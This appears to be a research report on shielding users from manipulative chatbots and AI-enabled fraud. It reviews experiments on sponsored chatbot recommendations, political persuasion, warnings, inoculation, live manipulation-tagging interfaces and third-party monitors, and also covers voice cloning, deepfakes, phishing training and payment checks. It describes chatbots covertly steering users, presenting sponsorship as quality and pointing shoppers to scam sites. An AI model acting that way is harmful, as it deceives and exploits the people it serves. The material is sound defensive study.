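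Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to what the chatbot was telling them. A reader can skip an advertisement on a search page because it has its own slot, but in the chat, everything the model wrote about every book was part of the advertisement. A more informative label might read "We earn money if you choose this book, and that may affect what this chatbot tells you about the others." A provider would have to test that wording and check that the model does not undermine it, since some models in the experiment presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

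The experiment does not show that the buyers were worse off. The sponsored books were no worse than the rest on average, and people in all five groups were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar. After learning about the promotion, about 5 per cent more of those who had used a persuasive chatbot took the money. The harm would be greater with a loan or a medicine, where the product that pays the most commission may be the worst one for the customer.

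In *Just Ask for a Table*, a user's short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This makes sense if sponsored options appeal to users largely because the alternatives are described blandly, since a table gives every option the same columns. But the tests measured what models recommended, not what shoppers chose. Users also have to think of asking for a table, and the chatbot still fills it in.

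### Noticing a sales pitch and resisting it

People can notice that a chatbot is steering them and follow it anyway. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 61 per cent noticed, perhaps because the bias was easier to see with only two products than in the bookshop. Yet roughly 36 per cent of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had steered them the other way. The effect was smaller, but still present, among those who noticed.

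People can recognize manipulation and still be persuaded by it. A customer who knows that an assistant is on commission may have no other source of information about the product, so most of their reasons still come from the sales pitch. Someone can also miss the manipulation completely and turn down a hotel because it costs too much.

Users may notice manipulation and still be swayed by it, or resist it without noticing it. The formula for residual risk doesn't account for this, because it assumes that users have to notice a harm before they can avert it. An assessor should therefore measure users' choices directly and report separately whether they noticed the manipulation.

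### A warning before the conversation

A simple way to prepare users is to have them read a paragraph about how chatbots can mislead them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a paragraph in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The paragraph explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their mind about a political question.

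In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was a score on a 100-point scale that combined four questions about housing with a choice between two charities. The warning reduced movement towards the chatbot's position by 1.81 points, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.89.

In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change by 3.23 points, with a plausible range from almost zero to 6.51. A third group was also told which side the chatbot would argue for, but their reduction of 3.50 points was not detectably different.

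Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand report that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 per cent. This seems high given two other figures in the same paper. The combined reduction was 2.06 points, which is only about 24 per cent of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average.

The results differ because of the order of calculation. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then combined the 32 percentages. The 2.06 and 8.42 come from two other averages, in which the same topic can have very different weights.

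Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot moves people by 4 points in a large study and the warning removes 2 of them. In a small study, the chatbot moves people by 12 points and the warning removes 6. The warning halves the movement in both studies. If the large study has nine tenths of the weight in the average reduction, that average is 2.4 points. If the two studies count equally in the average movement, that average is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a reduction of 30 per cent, which is wrong for both studies because the two averages weight them differently.

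Something similar probably happened here, since 2.06 is close to the result of the larger first experiment. The 8.42 is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 16.3, so it is unwise to divide by it. The relative effect is better described as "about half" and the absolute effect as "about two points out of 100". A provider should publish both, because halving a tiny effect protects very few people.

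Some of the unwarned group's movement may not have been persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when they answer again, and because the chatbot nearly always argued against the person's starting view, this drift would look like persuasion. A warning could not remove it, so the true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48 per cent.

The warning worked better than the bookshop's labels, perhaps because it explained how a chatbot can mislead. Or perhaps people resist more readily when they already have an opinion, which is more common with politics than with an unfamiliar novel. Nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of wording on the same task. People also have to notice and remember a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reduced their chatbot's influence by disclosing its persuasive aim, but fewer people remembered that disclosure (79 per cent) than remembered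 the plain AI label.

### Inoculation and learning how models work

Inoculation, or prebunking, means showing people manipulative tactics in advance so that they can resist them. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened threat. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies it to AI literacy and argues that people need to experience AI's failures, not just be told about them. The paper cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which protection extended to arguments the inoculation had not covered. It also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

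Most of the evidence comes from fixed material such as posts and videos. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people distinguish reliable information from misinformation without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies, with 7,286 people, in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but improved their judgment of what was true only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

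In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a more active lesson, a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic in which the user plays a language model in training. The user first predicts the next word, then imitates example answers, and finally picks the response that would earn the higher reward, while a score rises or falls with each choice. Some exercises deal with persuasion, such as producing messages that urge someone to lose weight.

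Of the study's 274 participants, some did the tutorial and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then used one of three chatbots: one that asked for donations to Save the Children, one that pushed for money without naming a cause, or a booking system that featured certain hotels.

The odds of persuasion were 42 per cent lower after the tutorial. Among people who had watched the video, 32.4 per cent agreed to pay the chatbot designed simply to get money. Cutting the odds, rather than the probability, by 42 per cent would bring that to about 22 per cent. The plausible range runs from 4 to 65 per cent lower odds, so the true effect could be very small. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary.

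Fan and colleagues expected the tutorial to work by raising AI literacy. It raised participants' self-rated literacy on a shortened MAILS questionnaire, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI did not explain the result either, since it fell by a similar amount in both groups.

The questionnaire may measure the wrong thing, because it relies on self-ratings. Alternatively, the examples of persuasion may have produced the effect, with the simulated training serving only as a pleasant way to present them. Testing the tutorial without those examples would help settle this. If the second explanation is right, a course could leave out the reward scores and concentrate on the persuasion tactics.

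### Revealing tactics during the conversation

Warnings and tutorials end before the manipulation begins. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface, DISARM, that works during the chat. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. Each person sent it seven to ten messages.

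About half of the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed them a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and identified the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, it marked manipulative replies with small tags. Participants could click a tag to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less.

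This is the largest effect of the four defences, but DISARM produced its disclosures by displaying the chatbot's own plan for each reply, not by detecting manipulation. The researchers had made the chatbot write these plans, including which tactic and hidden aim to use. An outside company offering such a tool would have only the text of the conversation.

Smith and colleagues tried working from the text but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11). The 78 per cent is therefore an estimate of what DISARM could do if someone solved the detection problem.

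The study also did not include an honest chatbot. Everyone with DISARM received manipulative advice and a notice warning them about it, so the results would have been just as good if people had stopped believing anything the chatbot wrote. The chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, which a determined fraudster would not do. Because participants saw the notice, tags and explanations together, the notice alone might have been nearly as effective.

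Even when they could see the tactics, users did not resist in about 40 per cent of their messages. They argued with the content of the advice in 28 per cent and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Users who went along more often also changed their beliefs more, although they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

Smith and colleagues suggest helping users to reply with, for example, a request for evidence or another perspective. Buttons that send these requests would be easy to add. Smith and colleagues also warn of a "protective honeypot", in which the presence of warnings reassures people that it is safe to carry on. If the manipulation is serious, the interface should help the user leave.

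### Warnings from a separate monitor

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a working detector in their AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat while a second language model checks each exchange. When the model flags a possible dark pattern, the dog barks, names the suspected type and shows a question for the user to think about. This is a just-in-time warning, one that appears when a risk is detected.

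The 150 participants were in five groups of 30. Each person received 28 messages, ten of which contained scripted manipulation, and could flag any they found suspicious.

| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Just-in-time warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
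| Just-in-time warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. One decision shows the effect clearly. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than its neighbour, compared with 13 per cent of the group with dismissible warnings. (The required reply is a form of cognitive forcing.)

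AI Watchdog failed on the main outcome chosen in advance, participants' flagging of manipulation. Four fifths of all participants flagged nothing. Some may have noticed a trick without flagging it, but those given the dismissible warning did not report more awareness of manipulation afterwards either. They followed fewer bad suggestions but did not become measurably better at identifying them.

The study had only 30 people in each group, so it does not show that warnings during the chat work better than a briefing beforehand. The briefings reduced compliance to about 60 per cent, and a larger study might find that they work too. Participants also did not have to pay for the hotel or stay in it, so they may have chosen less carefully than they would on a real trip.

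### What the four results measure

The percentages from the four studies look comparable, but they describe different things:

| Study and defence | Evidence of resistance | Evidence of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand: short warning | About half as much change in political attitudes | Not part of the main results |
| Fan and colleagues: LLMimic | 42% lower odds of paying or of choosing the featured hotel | Ratings of how persuasive and ethical the chatbot was |
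| Smith and colleagues: DISARM | 78% less movement towards a harmful belief | Advice seemed more biased: 5.6 against 4.3 on a 7-point scale |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues: dismissible just-in-time warning | Compliance down from 71.7% to 53.7%, a relative fall of 25% | No detectable rise in flagging or awareness |

Ratings of attitudes or beliefs can fall without a matching change in behavior. DISARM had a smaller effect on whether people planned to act on the chatbot's advice than on how ethical they considered the chatbot. AI Watchdog has the smallest percentage reported in the table, but that figure is based on choices, which are closer to the harm a service needs to prevent.

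### False alarms and lost benefits

AI Watchdog's detector agreed with the script 92 per cent of the time when the researchers chose it, but only about 80 per cent of the time during the experiment. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised about four alarms on the other 18 messages. Nearly a third of its alarms were therefore on messages not scripted to be manipulative. A few of these may have caught unscripted manipulation, but human coders found very little of it.

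Ordinary conversations probably contain far fewer manipulative messages. If 20 of 1,000 messages were manipulative (an invented figure) and the detector performed as it did in the experiment, it would correctly flag about 17 of them and wrongly flag more than 200 harmless ones. More than 90% of its alarms would be false.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which repeated security warnings lost their effect, although changing their appearance slowed the decline. They also cite research in which people ignored warnings less often when the warnings appeared during a pause in their task. A monitor could delay minor warnings until the user is about to pay or share something private, and interrupt immediately only for serious ones.

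A defence against manipulation can also make people reject good advice. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a chatbot might reasonably urge a user to see a doctor about a lump. A user who has just read that chatbots manipulate people may dismiss that advice as manipulation. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning, but they did not test whether people still accepted honest persuasion.

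Fan and colleagues came closest to testing it. Their tutorial appeared to reduce persuasion by the charity as well as by the chatbot that solicited money for nothing. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more on average to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). This might reflect better judgment, but the averages exclude everyone who refused, and the groups who paid may have differed in other ways.

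Nobody yet knows how long any of the four defences lasts, because each study measured its effects in a single session. This matters most for false intimacy, because a companion chatbot can build a relationship over months, and the user may barely remember a warning from the first day. A warning that worked on a stranger's sales pitch could also fail against a companion that the user regards as a friend.

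### Who should run a monitor

The provider is in the best position to detect manipulation because it can see the model's instructions and sometimes its reasoning, but it may also profit from the manipulation. If a shop has told its chatbot to favour certain products, it could disclose that instruction to users and let auditors inspect it. This would be far more reliable than using a classifier to guess from the chatbot's text whether it is manipulative.

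An outside monitor has less information but fewer conflicts of interest. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose a third-party AI that oversees the conversation while leaving decisions to the user. The monitor has to read everything, and they cite a survey in which 82 per cent of people considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue that the monitor should run on the user's own device. Their prototype did not, but they chose a model with freely available weights to make this possible later.

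A company could also use a monitor to manipulate people. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people with more trust in AI followed more of the bad suggestions and reported less awareness of manipulation. A company that monitored many conversations could work out who was easiest to steer and use or sell that information. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot. An assessor should also ask who pays for the monitor, because a free one funded by advertising has the same conflict of interest as the shop.

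### Testing a defence

To test a defence, a provider should first identify a decision that could hurt its users, such as choosing an overpriced loan, and the tactics most likely to lead them to the harmful choice. It then needs one version of the chatbot that manipulates users towards the worse option and another that gives honest reasons for the better one. It should randomly assign people to one of the versions, with or without the defence, making four groups. If the defence includes a detector, the detector has to work from the text of the conversation, as it would in real use.

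The participants must be real people, not AI models. OpenAI has reported success rates of up to 57 per cent when one AI model tried to get money out of another, while only 32.4 per cent of the people in Fan and colleagues' comparison group paid. The participants' choice should have real consequences, such as affecting a small bonus. They must consent beforehand and learn the truth afterwards, as in a test with planted faults, but here the provider must also correct any false beliefs.

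Studies should have participants make their choice before asking whether they noticed manipulation, because the question itself is a warning. They should also count unanswered choices separately. In the AI Watchdog study, participants left 18 per cent of the decisions at the end of the two tasks unanswered, and the researchers counted these as resistance, although some participants may just have been tired.

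Suppose the test gives these results (the figures are invented):

| Invented result | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative chatbot: chose the worse loan | 60% | 35% |
| Honest chatbot: chose the better loan | 70% | 60% |

The defence prevents 25 bad choices in every 100 manipulative conversations and costs 10 good choices in every 100 honest ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when the share of manipulative conversations, *m*, is high enough:

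*25 × m > 10 × (1 − m), so m > 10/35, or about 29 per cent*

Few reputable services will be that bad. If falling for manipulation does five times as much harm as missing good advice, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. This kind of defence might suit a marketplace full of commission-driven sales bots but not a hospital's appointment assistant.

The provider also needs enough participants to detect the harm. About 60 people per group would usually be enough to detect the fall from 60 to 35 per cent, but detecting the fall from 70 to 60 per cent takes about 350 per group, so a small study could easily miss the harm while detecting the benefit.

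Finally, as with literacy training, the provider should repeat the test later, adding at least one tactic that the defence did not cover. Only some participants should receive a reminder first. If only the reminded group still resists manipulation, the provider has to keep repeating the warning and should measure how quickly people stop reading it.

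## Protecting people from AI-assisted fraud

A fraudster who phones a parent using a clone of their daughter's voice will not provide an AI label, a cancel button or a way to complain. The parent counts as a user because they receive the AI's output directly, but they did not choose the service and have no account with its provider. They have to rely on their own judgment, on habits agreed in advance, and on banks and other organisations that the fraudster does not control.

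### Recent losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gave AI its own section for the first time in its annual report for 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news summary of the report, lists 22,364 AI-labelled complaints and $893 million in losses. Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to *New FBI Report* by AARP, the American organisation for people over 50.

| Fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 | All losses | Losses with an AI label | AI share |
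|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email fraud | $3.0 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

Calls that imitate a relative in trouble are the best-known use of voice cloning, but they cost a little over $5 million, a tiny part of the reported total.

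The AI shares are probably too low, because a complaint is labelled as AI-related only if the victim realised that AI was involved. But the label doesn't show that AI caused the loss. IC3 uses such labels only to track the medium or tool behind a crime, and some of these frauds would have worked without AI.

The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) puts reported consumer losses in the United States at $15.9 billion for 2025, including $3.5 billion lost to people impersonating businesses, officials or others. The FBI and FTC figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Because most victims never report fraud, the FTC estimates that consumers could have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the losses reported that year.

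Payment Expert (2026) reports that UK losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into transferring money themselves, rose 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million.

### Recognising cloned voices, faces and video

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and ran two listening tests.

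In one study, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be AI. The typical listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for two real clips of one person and 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices.

In the other test, 300 people knew they were listening for AI. They recognised 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Longer clips made them more accurate, but in the first test longer clips made people more likely to say the speaker was the same. Keeping a caller talking may therefore help only someone who is already suspicious.

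Those accuracy rates are too low for listeners to rely on the sound of a voice. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 calls from apparent relatives use a cloned voice. A listener as accurate as Barrington's participants would suspect six of the cloned calls and about 323 of the 990 real ones. Hanging up on every suspicious voice would cut off more than 50 real relatives for each fraudster and still let four cloned calls through.

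The participants were judging strangers' voices. A mother may do better with her own son's voice, or worse if the line is bad and he seems to be in hospital. Clones could also improve. Some AI-generated faces seem more human than real ones, but *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloned voices do not yet have this effect.

People are no better at telling real faces from deepfakes. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 still-image studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1 per cent.

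*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers, is the best summary of how well people detect deepfake video. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 57.3 per cent for video, with a plausible range from about 48 to 67 per cent. Average accuracy was 62.1 per cent for audio and 53.2 per cent for images. The search for papers took place in 2024, so these results do not cover the newest fakes.

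Stockner and colleagues and Diel and colleagues both put people's overall accuracy at about 56 per cent. Stockner and colleagues conclude that this is better than chance, while Diel and colleagues conclude that it is not, because their plausible range for all media, about 49 to 62 per cent, includes 50. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to send money, who would be wrong about 44 times in 100 either way.

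**Short training.** People detect deepfakes somewhat more accurately in experiments that try to improve their accuracy, but they are still wrong about a third of the time. Accuracy averaged 62.2 per cent in Stockner's review and 65.1 per cent in Diel's, where the methods included practice with feedback, help from an AI detector and exaggerating a fake's distortions. Somoray, Miller and Holmes also reviewed such attempts in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results.

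*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested about 12 minutes of training on 30 Mandarin speakers. Participants heard recordings labelled "human" or "AI", then judged which kind of voice was speaking in new sentences. They did poorly before the training and barely better afterwards. Their brain activity did begin to distinguish the two kinds of voice, which the researchers take as a sign that better training could work. It might, because these participants only listened to the recordings and had no practice with feedback. But a course based on the flaws in today's cloned voices would need updating whenever the cloning software improved.

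### What phishing training achieved

Employers have much more experience teaching people to spot fraudulent emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Every employee received a simulated phishing email each month for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, an ordinary error page.

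The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a statistically significant difference, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. Training cut clicks on a crude account warning from 3.4 per cent to about 1.1 per cent but made almost no difference to clicks on the holiday message. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

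The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who did not click on that month's email also got no lesson, although many of them clicked on a later one. The separate compulsory annual security course did not help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

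People who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than people who were given one and didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. But people had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson, but only scroll to a button to finish the static page. Those who finished the interactive lesson may therefore have been more careful to begin with, which weakens the argument.

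Results were more discouraging in an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021), where voluntary lessons offered after a click did not improve detection. In the group offered the lessons, 801 employees clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without them. Ho and colleagues also describe a later, smaller study by Lain's team in which training helped a little, but no more than emails warning staff of the consequences of failing again. The lessons may help mainly by reminding staff that phishing exists.

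The small average effect of training does little to protect a firm from an attack that needs only one click. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each with a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a given email, and training lowers this to 8.3 per cent (invented figures, apart from the difference of 1.7 points). The firm can expect about eight clicks instead of ten. If the employees decide independently, the chance that nobody clicks is below 1 in 5,000 with or without training. The firm therefore needs protection that still works after someone clicks.

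In the trial, training made almost no difference to clicks on the most convincing message, and AI makes convincing messages cheaper to produce. The trial tested links in emails, not voices or video calls, and a better course might achieve more. But there is reason to be just as sceptical of a course in spotting fake voices until someone has tested it in a workplace against an untrained group.

Teaching people to pause and think about what a message is asking them to do may be more useful than teaching them more rules for spotting phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues, with 355 students and staff at a university, in which this kind of mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than further training in rules did. This is one fairly small study, but pausing over the request remains useful when the message has no visible flaws.

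### Checks that work against a perfect fake

A fraudster with a flawless copy of a daughter's voice still cannot answer her phone. Checks of this kind do not require anyone to hear or see a difference:

| Defence | What it depends on | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the fake | Flaws that the person can perceive | Many experiments, mostly with poor results |
| Calling back on a known number | The real person still controlling that number | Advice and reasoning |
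| Family password | Relatives remembering it and keeping it secret | Advice and reasoning |
| Second approver | The second person checking independently | Advice and reasoning |
| Delayed payment | Someone raising a doubt before the money goes | Indirect evidence from warnings to victims |

The British consumer organisation Which? advises people to check claims directly with the organisation or person supposedly making them, using trusted contact details, and to be sceptical of pressure to act quickly. AARP gives similar advice but cites no test of whether it works. People who call back should take the number from the back of a bank card, an old bill or their phone's contact list, never from the suspicious message.

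Calling back a known number still seems to be a useful check against voice cloning, because cloning a voice doesn't give the fraudster control of the other person's phone. SecureWorld's argument that cloning has made callbacks unreliable therefore seems too pessimistic. However, criminals do sometimes take over a phone number, which IC3 lists as a separate crime type ("SIM swap"). For a large payment, it is therefore sensible to confirm through another channel too, such as a company's internal messaging system or, if the request appears to come from a relative, a visit.

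A **family password** helps when a relative really might be calling from an unfamiliar phone. The family should agree on the word in person and avoid anything that appears on social media. The person receiving the request should always ask for the word and never supply it. The family should also agree to hang up and call another relative if someone forgets the word, since a frightened grandparent will be tempted to trust the caller anyway. A short rehearsal once or twice a year would show whether everyone still knows it.

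A company can require two people to approve any large payment or change of bank details. The second person has to check the request at its source, for example by calling the supplier on the number already on file. If they only read the first person's note, one convincing call can fool them both. Adding a second person doesn't guarantee a second check, since two law firms worked on the Lacey brief and apparently neither checked the citations. The rule should also apply to requests from the chief executive, because fraudsters have the most reason to copy that person's voice.

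Delaying a payment gives people time to calm down, call back or talk to someone. The best evidence that this time can help comes from the FBI's Operation Level Up, which looks for victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. According to SecureWorld, it notified 3,780 victims in 2025 and prevented an estimated $225.8 million in losses, or roughly $60,000 per person. The estimate depends on how much victims would otherwise have sent, which nobody can know exactly.

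When the FBI contacted them, 78 per cent of those victims did not know they were being defrauded. A delay alone would probably have done little for them, because they would have gone on believing in the investment. A bank that holds a suspicious payment should therefore have a trained person speak to the customer during the delay. An hour's delay may be enough, though, for a panicked parent who has just had a call about an accident.

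### Fake shops in chatbot answers

People who want to check a shop may ask a chatbot for its official website, but the chatbot can send them to a fake one. In November 2026, the company Podqi published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity that covered about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy a brand and what its regional websites were. The test included 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026).

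Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. The risky sites included ones that impersonated real retailers and ones that sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 per cent showed it without comment and 9 per cent warned the shopper against it.

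The percentages depend on the questions asked. Questions about small brands or regional websites led to risky answers more often, so someone shopping for a famous brand in their home country probably faces less danger than the averages suggest. The test also counted what the chatbots showed, not how many people would have paid.

This fraud comes from outsiders who have misled the chatbot, unlike the deliberate sales tactics of a manipulative chatbot. A shopper needs a source that does not depend on the chatbot, such as the web address on the product's packaging or the manufacturer's list of authorised sellers. Likewise, someone who calls their bank on a number a chatbot gave them has not called back on a known number.

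### Testing a procedure

An employer can test these rules much as it tests phishing training, but it should count how many people complete the check, not how many spot the fake. Suppose a firm sends 50 employees a realistic but harmless request to change a supplier's bank details. 41 employees call to confirm, but three of those use the phone number given in the request. The procedure worked for 38 of the 50, or 76 per cent, with a plausible range of about 64 to 88 per cent.

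This result should hold up better than a detection score as fakes improve, since the 38 were protected by the number they called. The firm should still repeat the test with a more persuasive request, because people may skip the check when they feel sure. It should also include some genuine urgent requests and record how long the checks delay them, because staff will find ways around a rule that delays every ordinary invoice by a day.

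Employees should know that the firm runs such exercises, and managers should never punish someone for delaying a real payment to make the call. Once everyone has agreed to take part, a family can run a simpler version by having a relative call from an unfamiliar phone.

### Getting the money back

Some people will still pay, and redress is then the only protection left. Since October 2024, payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, and the sending and receiving firms share the liability. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, UK Finance, says that firms reimbursed 88 per cent of the losses within the scheme's scope in its first year.

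That is far higher than the 10 per cent redress rate in the invented service of 100,000 answers. At 88 per cent, the number of harms left without redress in that example would fall from 1,260 to 168. Reimbursement does not undo the distress, though, and the criminals may still keep the money.

Reimbursing victims may also prevent some fraud, because a bank that shares the cost has more reason to stop suspicious payments and close criminals' accounts. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator, which found that the scheme and the publication of firms' fraud records had reduced losses in their first year, by £73 million according to the article's title.

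This seems to conflict with the 19 per cent rise in losses that Payment Expert reports for 2025. Both could be right if losses would have risen faster without the rules. The figures may also cover different months and payments, since the scheme began in October 2024 and does not include every transfer. UK Finance argues that reimbursement is important but is not stopping the fraud. Victims in Britain now have a good chance of getting an eligible payment back, and knowing this may help them refuse a second fraudster who offers to recover the money for a fee.

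## Deciding how much protection to leave to users

Britain's reimbursement rules shift much of the cost of fraud from customers to payment firms, which can do more to prevent it. Engineers who design machines and medical devices must also decide how much risk to leave to users. Their safety standards call for making the product itself safer first, then adding safeguards, and only then informing users about the remaining risk.

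### Why information comes last

For machinery, both EU law and ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, put safe design first, then safeguards, then warnings. The European Commission's guide to the EU's Machinery Directive gives examples. A manufacturer worried about fire can replace a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that doesn't burn. If a machine needs a moving blade, the manufacturer can put a guard around it. Warnings and instructions deal with the remaining risk, but they "must not be a substitute for inherently safe design measures" or for safeguards where these are possible.

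Information comes last because it is the least reliable protection. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an earlier edition of the standard, explains that protection built into a machine is likely to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail and users may not follow information. A fluid that doesn't burn protects even a tired operator who has lost the manual, while a warning works only if the operator notices, understands and follows it every time. The 2010 edition keeps this order, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 12100:2010*, and ISO retains the three steps in a draft revision.

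ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, has the same three steps. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an article from the British standards body BSI, adds that manufacturers must verify that each measure is in place and works, and check that it creates no new risks. A chatbot provider that added a warning without testing it on users would not meet these requirements.

The two sets of rules seem to differ on alarms. BSI counts them as safeguards, while the Commission puts warning sounds and lights under information. This matters for chatbots because a provider could present a just-in-time warning as a safeguard. It is safer to classify a measure by what happens when the user ignores it. A pop-up that the user can close is information, even if the system that triggers it detects risks accurately. A block on payments to a known fraudster's account is a safeguard because it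 works even if the user reads nothing.

ISO did not write either standard for chatbots, and a companion chatbot is usually not legally a medical device, so most providers have no duty to follow this order. The reasoning still applies to them, because employees closed phishing lessons within seconds and testers approved dangerous commands, much as machine operators ignore warning signs.

### Applying the order to a companion chatbot

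Suppose a companion chatbot makes it hard for lonely users to end a conversation, and some lose sleep and see less of their friends. Several design choices could contribute. Bhat and Long argue that simulated typing, recalled memories and an affirming tone create an illusion of care. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, similarly argue that a chat's resemblance to human conversation gives people misleading ideas about AI.

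The provider could take measures at each step:

| Step | Possible measures | If the user ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Stop rewarding the model for long conversations; remove the fake typing and the "I miss you" notifications | They still work |
| Safeguards | Block replies that reproach users for leaving; switch off notifications at night | They still work, although the filter will miss some replies |
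| Information | Show an AI notice; report the hours spent each week; teach users about emotional manipulation | They give no protection |

Redesign could go much further, and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for a stronger focus on AI systems that don't converse at all. This could suit a spreadsheet helper, but a companion has to converse. Under the Commission's machinery guide, a product should also be fit for its function, which for a saw requires a sharp blade.

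The provider therefore has to separate the features users value from those that mainly serve its own interests. For example, a user may be glad that the companion remembers their sister's name, but few users would ask it to make them feel guilty for going to bed.

Changing the model is also less permanent than changing hydraulic fluid. Training can make clingy replies rarer without ruling them out, and the next model may behave differently. Removing the notification feature is more dependable because the model cannot restore it.

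### The case against relying on users

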